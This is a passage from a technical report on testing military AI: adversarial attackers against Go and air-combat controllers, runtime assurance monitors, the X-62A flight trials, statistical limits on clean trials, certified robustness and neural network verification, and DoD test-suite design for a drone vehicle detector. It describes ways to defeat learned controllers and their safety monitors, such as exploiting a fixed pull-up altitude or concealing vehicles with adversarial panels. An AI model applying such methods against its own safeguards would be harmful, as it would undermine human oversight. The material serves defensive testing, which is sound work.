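Look-ahead helped the defender against some attackers. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the program that had been through nine rounds of training, but 4 per cent when that program examined eight times as many positions. The defended programs also performed well against attacks they had already faced. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the programs to resist them. A controller could therefore score highly on a test that replays a fixed set of recorded attacks just because its developer had trained it on them.

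### Evidence from simulated air combat

DARPA ran a contest for dogfighting programs in 2019 and 2020. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulated opponents that the eight teams faced. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level. The most advanced had learned by self-play, fighting earlier copies of itself. It fought a range of these copies, strong ones more often than weak ones, so that it would not specialise in beating a single opponent.

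Pope and colleagues' program came second in the contest and beat an F-16 weapons-school graduate 5–0. That result is only weak evidence of how the program would perform against someone who had studied it. The simulator gave it the opponent's position, speed and attitude without sensor noise. Its results also depended on the opponent. One version won 58 and lost 15 of 100 fights against one computer opponent, but won 38 and lost 26 against another.

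Other simulations show larger failures against unfamiliar opponents. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) tests a learned agent against eight versions of a rule-based opponent, from 400 random starting positions. The agent came out ahead against all eight, but its performance fell sharply in some conditions. The most important factor was whether the opponent had a rule against flying too low, which the agent had learned to exploit. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), learned drone controllers sometimes crashed when their opponent hovered or flew erratically. The paper suggests training against more varied opponents.

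These failures came from unfamiliar behaviour. An opponent trained against a frozen copy of the controller could be more effective, but an enemy would find such training harder for aircraft than for Go. The rules of Go are the same in training and in a match, whereas an enemy has to model two aircraft, and errors in the model could spoil a trick that depends on exact timing. The enemy also needs a copy of the controller, or a close approximation, for a very large number of practice fights.

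Public software makes part of this work easier. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes an open-source simulator with the F-16's flight dynamics and reports a comparison of training methods that took a week. Aircraft controllers may be easier to attack than Go programs in one respect. Wang and colleagues note that attackers in simulated robotics can often win by causing small changes in the victim's actions, whereas in Go they have to induce a completely wrong move.

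A programme office could repeat the Go experiment on its own controller. Testers would freeze the controller and train several attackers from different random starts, each with the speed and turning limits of a real enemy aircraft. They should report how much computing they used, because an attack that takes a day to find is more worrying than one that takes a year.

Developers should also check why an attacker wins. Suppose an attacker beats the controller in 80 of 100 fights. The controller beats a simple scripted opponent in 95 of 100 fights, but the attacker loses to that same opponent in 90 of 100. The attacker evidently flies poorly but has found a specific weakness in the controller, which the developers can look for. If the attacker also beat the scripted opponent, it might just fly better than the controller.

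### Runtime assurance

Since testers can't find every weakness, engineers also limit the damage that a bad command can do. In runtime assurance, a trusted part of the system takes over from the learned controller before the aircraft crosses a safety limit. It needs four things:

- a safety limit, such as a minimum height;
- a monitor that measures how close the aircraft is to the limit;
- a backup controller, usually simple enough for engineers to analyse fully;
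- a switching rule that decides when the backup takes over.

The switching rule has to act early enough for the backup to succeed. Suppose a drone must not go below 300 metres and is descending at 50 metres per second. The backup needs half a second to take effect, and then pulls up at 20 metres per second squared. The drone loses 0.5 × 50 = 25 metres before the pull-up and 50² / (2 × 20) = 62.5 metres during it, so the backup must take over at 387.5 metres or higher. At 100 metres per second, the drone loses 50 metres before the pull-up and 250 metres during it, so the backup must take over at 600 metres or higher.

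A rule that always switched at 600 metres would cover both cases, but it would also interrupt a lot of harmless low flying. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes existing designs as overly conservative and adds that some could in principle still allow a violation. In simulated aircraft scenarios, the paper's own method guaranteed safety while leaving the experimental controller in charge more of the time. Such a guarantee holds only as far as the model of the aircraft is accurate.

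Engineers have other ways to reduce the interruptions. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a learned switching rule, which did better in a flight simulator than one designed by people. But the safeguard then contains a learned component, which needs its own testing. *Enforcing Safety at Runtime for Systems with Disturbances* (2020) describes a filter that alters only unsafe commands. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) presents a design in which the main controller may leave the region where the backup is known to work if it first shows that its plan is safe. This added freedom requires more computing in flight.

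Runtime assurance works for hazards that engineers can express as measurable limits, such as getting too close to the ground or another aircraft, or reaching speeds or making turns that would damage the aircraft. It can't recognise a wrong choice of target, because a drone may fly to a civilian truck without approaching any of these limits. To prevent this, the monitor would need its own reliable way of telling military trucks from civilian ones, which is what the controller lacks. The monitor also depends on its sensors, so an enemy who can falsify the measured height may be able to defeat it.

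An enemy might exploit the safeguard itself, as the dogfighting agent exploited its opponent's height rule. A pilot who knew that a drone always pulled up near 300 metres could force it down and wait for the pull-up. Testers should therefore train attackers against the complete aircraft, including its monitor and backup. They should count how often the backup takes over as well as how often the drone crashes.

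### From simulation to the X-62A

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends extensive simulation combined with "live, virtual, and constructive" testing. Live tests use real aircraft. In virtual tests, people fly simulated aircraft, and in constructive tests, software flies simulated aircraft against other software. The guidebook's methods also include adversarial testing, runtime assurance, automated searches for unusual results, and surrogate platforms, which stand in for the final vehicle.

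DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which followed the dogfighting contest, took a similar path. The contest began with constructive fights between programs and ended with a virtual one, with a pilot wearing a virtual-reality headset. DeMay and colleagues describe a plan to move from these simulated fights to small drones and then to full-size aircraft such as the F-16.

The full-size aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that engineers could replace the onboard autonomy software in minutes, and that pilots sometimes flew tests for two programmes within hours. Learned agents first flew the aircraft in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School called this the first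 use of machine-learning agents to control a fighter's flight path (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2024). The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results" (quoted in I-Connect007's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*).

The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. They sometimes produced a new version of the flight-control software within a day, according to Breaking Defense (2024).

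In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other. Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between agents. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that they never had to take over. Officials would not say how often the X-62A won, and Hefron said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely. Combat demonstrations continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*.

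The flights are good evidence that a team can test learned agents in a fighter with safety pilots, fail-safes and a gradual increase in difficulty, but much weaker evidence about any one agent. Even if all 21 flights had been identical trials, zero takeovers would be compatible with a true takeover rate of up to 13 per cent per flight. The software and the agents also changed between flights, so no single version flew all 21.

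The human opponent was also a colleague in a planned test and had not spent months practising against a copy of the agent, as a real adversary might. A future trial could come closer to that threat if testers first trained attackers in simulation and picked out the manoeuvres that worked best. A person learned the trick that beat KataGo, so a test pilot could probably learn some of these manoeuvres too and fly them against the X-62A with safety pilots on board.

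## What trials and proofs can guarantee

The X-62A's safety pilots did not take over in any of 21 test flights, but the true takeover rate could still have been as high as 13 per cent. This limit comes from a short calculation that applies to any run of trials without a failure.

Let p be the chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

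(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for more than about 30 trials. If a drone's detector finds the vehicle in 300 independent passes, the limit is 0.99 per cent. The trials then support a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the detector misses fewer than 1 per cent of vehicles in such conditions. A single miss in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

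A trial that allows no misses will often fail a good detector. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 300 passes without a miss. A buyer who can afford a longer trial should plan one that allows a few misses.

### Related trials

Testers often count frames instead of passes. Suppose the drone makes 30 passes and the testers score 10 frames from each. They have 300 results, but those from the same pass will usually agree. A standard correction from survey statistics is

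equivalent independent trials = total frames / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per pass, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same pass, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 frames count as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55 independent trials. If the detector misses nothing, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

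The correction is approximate. A clean trial gives no information about ρ because every result is the same, so testers have to estimate ρ from earlier trials in which the detector sometimes missed. If they have none, the cautious choice is to count each pass once, which gives a limit of 9.5 per cent for thirty clean passes.

### Conditions that an enemy chooses

These limits apply to the conditions from which the testers drew their trials. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the system receives in use. Testers can come close to this for weather by flying on randomly chosen days, but not for an enemy, who will look for conditions that make the detector fail.

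In the earlier tarpaulin example, where one arrangement in 1,000 hides a truck, 300 passes with random arrangements would probably all succeed. The 1 per cent limit would be correct for random arrangements but useless against an enemy who had found the arrangement that hides the truck. With the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, random sampling likewise missed near-collisions that a directed search found.

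Testers can treat each attempt by a red team, a group that plays the enemy, as a trial. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1 per cent. This estimate doesn't extend to a team with more time or a copy of the model. It also doesn't hold if the attackers learn from each failure, because their attempts are then not independent.

### Failures too rare to observe

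Some requirements set failure rates so low that no trial could last long enough to verify them. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the most frequently quoted is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil airliners. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, considers a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure if they ran one copy of the software, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

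Butler and Finelli also asked whether the history of repairs could shorten testing. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers remove faults, then extend it to predict future reliability. For six experimental programs, the models predicted that finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Faster simulation helps with systems that handle an input once an hour or once a day, but it helps less with a flight controller, which handles ten or more a second. Testers also have to judge whether each output was right.

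Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by another route. They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 99 per cent chance of completing a ten-hour mission but only a 50 per cent chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. To have even odds that it will run for a billion hours without failure, an observer must first see it do so for a billion hours. A developer's good record adds little confidence. If ten earlier products from the same process all met their targets, a similar calculation gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of doing so.

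Testing can show that a system meets modest reliability targets. To show that a drone's controller fails less than once in 1,000 hours, ten drones would have to fly 300 hours each without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the complexity that makes faults more likely also protects against the enemy. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that testers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

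The 3,000 flight hours are evidence only about the software version that was tested. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. The same applies each time developers retrain a learned controller.

### Randomised smoothing

A trial tests a sample of inputs, while a proof covers every input in a stated set, including any that an enemy might pick from it. For image classifiers, the set usually contains all images within a certain distance of a test image. The largest distance for which the proof works is called the certified radius.

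Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to obtain such a radius for any classifier, however large. They add random noise to many copies of the image and take the label that the classifier gives most often. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classify 100 such copies, and note the most common label.
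2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many receive that label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit p on the true probability of that label, with 99.9 per cent confidence.
4. If p is above one half, report the label and the radius. Otherwise give no answer.

The general formula for the radius is

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where p_A is the lower limit for the top label and p_B is an upper limit for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A, and the formula reduces to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.25 and p_A is 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

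The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst classifier that still gives the top label to 99 per cent of the original cloud. If an attacker moves the image by 0.25, even this classifier gives that label to 91 per cent of the new cloud. At 0.50 the share is 63 per cent, and at 0.58 it falls to one half, where the majority label could change.

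The statistical part of the procedure uses the same calculation as a clean run of trials. If all n noisy copies receive the same label, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/n), so about 690 unanimous copies are enough for a limit of 0.99. The calculation's assumptions are better justified here than in a field trial because the testers generate the noise themselves, so the copies are independent and no enemy can influence them. But even 100,000 unanimous copies give a radius of only about 0.95 at this noise level.

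The certified radius limits the ℓ2 size of the whole change to the image. In a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, a radius of 0.58 allows a change of about one and a half brightness steps (out of 255) to every pixel. The usual laboratory attack, which changes every pixel by 0.03, has an ℓ2 size of 3. The ground crew's panel, which changes 600 pixels by 0.5, has a size of about 12, or 21 times the certified radius. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes the guarantee as covering additive changes, in which the attacker adds a number to each pixel value. This poorly describes how an image changes when a truck is seen from a new angle.

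Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. On ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and 12 per cent at a radius of 3. For the same model and limit, the true figure lies between certified accuracy, which can be too low because the proof was too cautious, and robust accuracy, which can be too high because the attacks missed inputs that fool the model.

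A drone would also have to use the smoothed classifier in flight, since the proof doesn't apply to the original one. With 100 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per picture and gave no answer for 12 per cent of them. An attacker may be able to increase that share. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds on a 2019-era graphics card, although *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method nearly ten times faster than the standard one.

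*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that smoothing is unsuitable where security demands an absolute guarantee, even if its error rate is below 0.1 per cent. It proposes networks of up to a billion parameters whose outputs can change only at a limited rate as the input changes. This limit gives a certificate without sampling. For the drone detector, which already gets 7 per cent of unaltered images wrong, a 0.1 per cent risk of a false certificate matters much less than the certificate's small radius.

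### Certificates against panels

Masking defences address a threat more like the ground crew's panel. The software covers one region of the picture at a time and classifies each masked copy. It chooses the masks so that any patch up to a stated size fits inside at least one.

Suppose every masked copy of an unaltered picture is labelled "truck". If an enemy then adds a patch that changes the picture's label to "field", the copy whose mask hides the patch is still labelled "truck". Because the labels differ, the software raises an alarm, wherever the patch is and whatever its pattern.

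The simple version works only if the model gives all the masked copies of the unaltered picture the same label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to some pictures whose copies get different labels or that the model gets wrong. *MRCert* (2026) aims to recover the right label as well, with a guarantee for patched pictures that arrive after deployment.

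The stated size is a problem for military testers because the enemy can use a larger panel, or several panels at once. A mask big enough to cover a whole roof may also hide the vehicle.

### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification analyzes the network's arithmetic directly. Testers write a specification that gives a range for every input and a condition the outputs must meet. A program then tries to prove that no input within these ranges breaks the condition, or to find a counterexample, an input that breaks it.

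For example, a tiny network might take one number x between −1 and 1 and have two neurons, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). Its output is 1.5 − a − b, and a positive output means "vehicle". The testers want to prove that the output is positive for every x in that range.

Bound propagation carries the input range forward through the network. Since a and b can each be anywhere from 0 to 1, the output must lie between −0.5 and 1.5. This doesn't prove the property, because the calculation allows a and b to be 1 at the same time, which no value of x can cause. The program therefore splits the input range at 0. When x is positive, b is 0, and when x is negative, a is 0. The output is at least 0.5 in both cases, which proves the property.

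A constraint solver treats the network as a set of equations and looks for an input x that makes the output zero or negative. Each neuron is either on or off, so to prove that no such x exists, the solver has to rule out every combination. With 300 neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check individually. The best current tools use bounds to discard most of them.

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Each of its 45 small networks takes five numbers describing the positions and motion of two aircraft and chooses one of five pieces of advice on turning. A typical property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, ahead and approaching. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the original checks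 took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per case, three tools settled all 186 cases, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47.

A counterexample is a situation in which the advice breaks the stated rule. It may not lead to a collision, so an engineer has to check whether the situation can arise and what happens next. A proof about one piece of advice doesn't show that two aircraft stay apart over a whole encounter. To prove that, the tool also needs a model of how the aircraft move.

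### The 2026 competition

The competition tested 13 tools. In its main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or 94 per cent. Almost a third of the cases concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters, so results on particular tasks are more informative:

| Task | Size | Time limit per case | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 parameters | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
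| Small vision transformers, changes of 1/255 | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures, small pixel changes | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | 5 minutes on average | 66 of 72 |
| VGG16, full-size photographs | 138 million parameters | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The cases in the last row start with changes to a single pixel, so the result is less impressive than it looks. How much the attacker may change and how the developers trained the network can matter more than the network's size. For the YOLO detector, a proof shows that at least one box still finds the object. This is close to what a drone needs, although a drone's pictures would be much larger. On a set of road-sign classifiers, with changes of 1 to 15 brightness steps, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples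 in 45 cases, and no tool proved any case robust.

Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. For CIFAR-10 pictures and changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value, Ladner and colleagues list a leading network trained for provable robustness. It gets 57 per cent of unaltered pictures right and is proven to get 35 per cent right under any change within that limit. The most robust model on the RobustBench leaderboard gets 94 per cent of unaltered pictures right and 75 per cent under attack. The 75 per cent figure has not been proven, but a buyer who wanted a proof would have to accept much lower accuracy on unaltered pictures.

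The tools also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Act reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, far more than any other tool. The designers of that test had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the competition was unlikely to expose a false proof. Act gave ten wrong answers in other tests, so a second tool needs to confirm its extra proofs. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second overall with no recorded errors.

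Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues warn that borderline results can depend on how the network runs. In the AlphaDogfight contest, changing the graphics processor turned some wins into losses. A proof for a flight controller should therefore leave a margin larger than the rounding error on the aircraft's own computer.

### Which military requirements can be specified

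A tool can only prove a requirement that testers can express as numbers going into the network and numbers coming out:

| Requirement | Can testers specify it? | What a proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The avoidance network never advises a turn towards a nearby aircraft | Yes, as ranges of distance, angle and speed | Sensor errors and later manoeuvres |
| A retrained controller gives almost the same commands as the old one | Yes, over stated sensor readings | Whether the old commands were right |
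| The detector's answer survives a small change to every pixel | Yes, for each test image | New images and larger changes |
| The detector recognises a truck from any angle | Only through a model of how the picture changes | Views that the model gets wrong |
| The detector finds every military vehicle | No | – |
| A false report never misleads the planning agent | No | – |

The second row has become easier to write because the competition's new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows a property to involve several networks, which the old format did not.

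Changes of viewpoint are harder to verify. In one set of competition cases, testers calculated how a room would look as a camera moved, then asked whether a classifier's answer could change. The winner proved that the answer could not change in 93 of 100 cases, but the camera movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set replaced the camera on a taxiing aircraft with an image-generating network, so that tools could vary the aircraft's position and heading. Nine tools settled all 60 cases. Those proofs cover only the pictures that the network can produce, which are unlikely to show an enemy's panel.

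No one can write the fifth requirement because no formula separates the pictures that show a military vehicle from those that don't. If there were one, the drone could use it instead of a learned detector. Littlewood and Strigini made the related point that a proof about ordinary software applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

A proof about a text classifier also may not cover every wording an enemy could use. For the sentence classifiers in the competition, researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around those lists. The tools then checked every point in the box, but a new wording may fall outside it, and some points inside may not correspond to any sentence. The 662 counterexamples in 1,080 cases therefore don't show how often an enemy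 could find wording that fools the classifier.

Whether the planning agent is wrong to postpone an attack depends on whether the bridge is really down, and no range of inputs can express that. Engineers can still prove some properties of the ordinary code around the model. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a system that produces an output only if two modules agree. A command system could have a similar rule that its software releases an order only after recording an officer's approval.

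## What a standard defence test suite must contain

Two laboratories could test the drone's detector carefully and still report robust accuracies of 41 and 60 per cent, because they chose different images, limits or attack software. If the two laboratories each tested a different company's detector, a buyer comparing the results could not tell how much of the difference came from the tests. A test suite avoids this problem because it is a fixed set of data, attacks, procedures and scores that testers apply in the same way to many models.

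A test suite can only sample the ways a system might fail. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems, written for government teams that run developmental tests, states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Suite designers therefore have to decide in advance what they want to find out.

The guidebook calls for test teams to work with the people who write requirements and make sure that a practical test programme could check each requirement. "The detector shall resist adversarial attack" would not qualify because it does not specify the attack, the conditions or the acceptable failure rate. NIST's draft guidance on language-model benchmarks similarly advises evaluators to begin by documenting what they want to measure and how they will use the results (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*).

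### A one-page specification

A suite has eight parts. One of them is the operational design domain, which means the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the imaginary drone, the whole specification fits on a page:

| Part | Entry for the drone detector |
|---|---|
| Mission task | Report parked military vehicles on roads and in fields |
| Operational design domain | Daylight, 60 to 120 metres above farmland or villages, with or without snow, no heavy rain or fog |
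| Data | 1,000 stored images and 100 separate passes in each field condition, all unseen by the developers |
| Threat models | The laboratory tester, the ground crew and the workshop with a captured drone |
| Attack procedure | Stored images: AutoAttack at 8/255, then one week of adaptive attack. Field: a plain vehicle, a random panel, netting, and a panel designed for each of the two field attackers |
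| Scores | Miss rate and false-alarm rate, reported separately for each condition and vehicle type |
| Pass mark | At most 14 misses in 100 passes in every field condition, and at most 5 false alarms in 100 passes over empty ground |
| Version rules | Images and attacks stay fixed for a year. Any change to the model, the image software or the reporting threshold creates a new test article |

The pass mark depends on what the mission requires. Suppose a commander wants a 95 per cent chance that two passes over a field will find a vehicle parked there. If misses on the two passes are independent, the miss rate p must satisfy p² ≤ 0.05, so p can be at most about 22 per cent. If the detector misses no more than 14 times in 100 test passes, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its true miss rate is below that limit. In the invented field trial described earlier, the detector missed 10 plain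 vehicles, 30 with a random panel, 45 under netting and 60 with an adversarial panel. It would pass on plain vehicles and fail in the other three conditions.

Assuming that passes are independent makes the drone look more reliable than it is, because a panel that hides a vehicle on one pass will probably hide it on the next. Testers should also fly some passes in pairs and count how often the drone misses the vehicle on both.

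The pixel attack has no pass mark because the enemy can't directly alter the pixels in the drone's images. It is still useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses cheaply before the field trial.

Developers have an incentive to narrow the operational design domain, because excluding a condition such as snow may raise the detector's score. But the drone then shouldn't fly over snow, and an enemy who learns of the limit can move vehicles when it snows. A suite should therefore include some tests just outside the domain, reported separately, to show whether performance falls gradually or collapses.

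### Scores that fit the mission

Accuracy treats a missed vehicle and a false alarm as equally bad, and a commander rarely does. A detection cost function gives them different weights. In its usual form, with the cost of a false alarm set to 1, it is

cost = C × P(vehicle) × miss rate + P(no vehicle) × false-alarm rate

Here C is the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss, and P(vehicle) is the share of images in use that show a military vehicle. Suppose that share is 2 per cent, whereas half of the 1,000 test images show a vehicle. The developers can choose between two reporting thresholds:

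| Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy on the test images | Cost if C = 10 | Cost if C = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 10% | 4% | 93% | 0.059 | 0.139 |
| Higher | 20% | 1% | 89.5% | 0.050 | 0.210 |

The lower threshold gives better accuracy. The higher one is slightly better for a unit that would accept ten false alarms to avoid one miss, but clearly worse for a unit that would accept fifty. The suite's designers have to get this number, C, from the people who will use the drone, and set it before anyone sees the results.

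Any single score can also hide a failure that matters to one mission. Suppose a test contains 900 trucks and 100 missile launchers. Detector A finds 90 per cent of each. Detector B finds 882 trucks but only 18 launchers. Both find 900 of the 1,000 vehicles, but B would be of little use to a unit hunting launchers. The specification therefore calls for separate results. However, if the test contains only a few launchers, the launcher score will be very uncertain.

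### Four kinds of dataset

The Department of Defense's manual 5000.101, which governs operational testing, divides data by who may see it and what they may use it for:

| Dataset | Use | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the model. Testers may not use it to evaluate operational performance | Developers |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning, and tuning settings such as the size of each training step | Developers |
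| Test | Measuring the finished model's capabilities and limits | Developers and testers share it |
| Independent test | Judging operational performance | Testers only |

Developers can overfit a test set they can see without cheating. They try a new version, keep it if the score rises, and repeat. After many rounds, the model performs better on those images than on others of the same kind. The independent test set guards against this because developers never receive it and it must not share any examples with the other three sets.

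The manual also says the independent set should represent real operations, draw on existing scenarios such as those used for defence planning, and grow over time. It should mix data like the training data with new kinds, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. Such inputs are a practical concern for drones. At a 2026 geospatial conference, Damien Tyrrell of the drone company Shield AI argued that false data is worse than no data if the system trusts it (SpaceWatch.Global, *GEOINT 2026*, 2026).

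A programme manager and the testing organisations jointly appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data. Testers get access to the training data, so that they can check it for overlap with the test data, and to the model's technical specifications, including the parameters they need to run a white-box attack.

The ban on shared examples still allows near-duplicates of test images in the training data. If a drone films one truck for ten seconds, neighbouring frames are different examples but almost the same picture. A developer could train on the odd-numbered frames, and the detector would do very well on the even-numbered ones. The trusted agent should therefore keep whole flights, places and individual vehicles out of the training data. The APRICOT collection of photographed patches separates its development and test sets in a similar way.

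Under one passage of the manual, developers and testers share the "test datasets", but under a later one, testers withhold "the test datasets" for independent testing. The later passage presumably refers to the independent set, so a contract should name that set.

The manual requires live-fire testing, which examines a system's survivability and lethality, to include data poisoning, interrogation (querying the model for information), evasion and extraction attacks. Its glossary describes extraction as retrieving information from data with AI techniques, whereas NIST's taxonomy uses the word for the theft of a model. The manual sets no pass marks and no limits on the attacker, so a test suite still needs its own threat models.

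Two of the three kinds of system described so far fall largely outside these rules. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers the drone's detector but not a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning or a planning agent built on a language model. The 2025 guidebook likewise leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions.

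### Measuring coverage of conditions

A set of 1,000 images can still contain no snow. To find such gaps, testers list the factors that might affect the detector, such as season, height, viewing angle and vehicle type, and divide each into a few levels. Ten factors at three levels each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and the drone would have to make almost six million passes to cover each one 100 times.

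Pairwise coverage is a cheaper target. It requires every level of each factor to appear at least once with every level of every other factor. A small case shows how this saves work. Suppose there are three factors with two levels each, which gives eight combinations. These four passes include every pair of settings:

| Pass | Sun | Ground | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Snow | 60 m |
| 2 | High | Grass | 120 m |
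| 3 | Low | Snow | 120 m |
| 4 | Low | Grass | 60 m |

Ten factors with three settings each form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs of factors. Each pair of factors has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of settings, so there are 405 pairs of settings to cover. Every pass covers 45 of these, and a well-chosen plan needs only about 15 different combinations of settings to cover them all.

Testers can apply the same count to images they already have. If the 1,000 stored images contain 332 of the 405 pairs, coverage is 82 per cent, and the film crew can use the list of the 73 missing pairs to decide where to go next. Testers should first strike out impossible pairs, such as fresh snow on a ripe wheat field. To judge whether a test is adequate, the manual suggests a related measure that compares the combinations of features in the data with those in the operational environment. It also suggests measuring how much the test data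 differ from the training data.

Pairwise coverage can miss failures that need three conditions together. None of the four passes in the small example combines low sun, snow and a height of 60 metres. If long shadows on snow confuse the detector only from close up, these passes will not reveal the failure, even though they cover every pair of settings. The full problem has 120 groups of three factors, each with 27 possible triples of settings, for a total of 3,240. Fifteen combinations can include at most 15 × 120 = 1,800 of these triples, so at least 1,440 remain untested.

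Coverage also records only that a condition was present, not that the detector handled it correctly. Conventional software usually gives the same answer each time, so one run per combination can reveal a fault. A detector that gets 7 per cent of ordinary images wrong may fail or succeed on one image by chance, so each combination needs repeated passes. The count also doesn't reflect how often conditions occur, because a rare pair adds as much to the total as a common one.

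This scheme doesn't work for an enemy's panel. Testers can add "panel present" as a factor, but its levels would cover only a few of the vast number of possible patterns. They have to search for a harmful pattern separately, ideally under the combinations of conditions where the detector already does worst.

### Synthetic data

Computer-generated images can supply scenes that are expensive or dangerous to film, and the manual allows them in the training and independent sets. They also give testers exact labels and exact control of the lighting. But a rendered image may be easier for the detector than a real one, or may contain artefacts that the detector reacts to.

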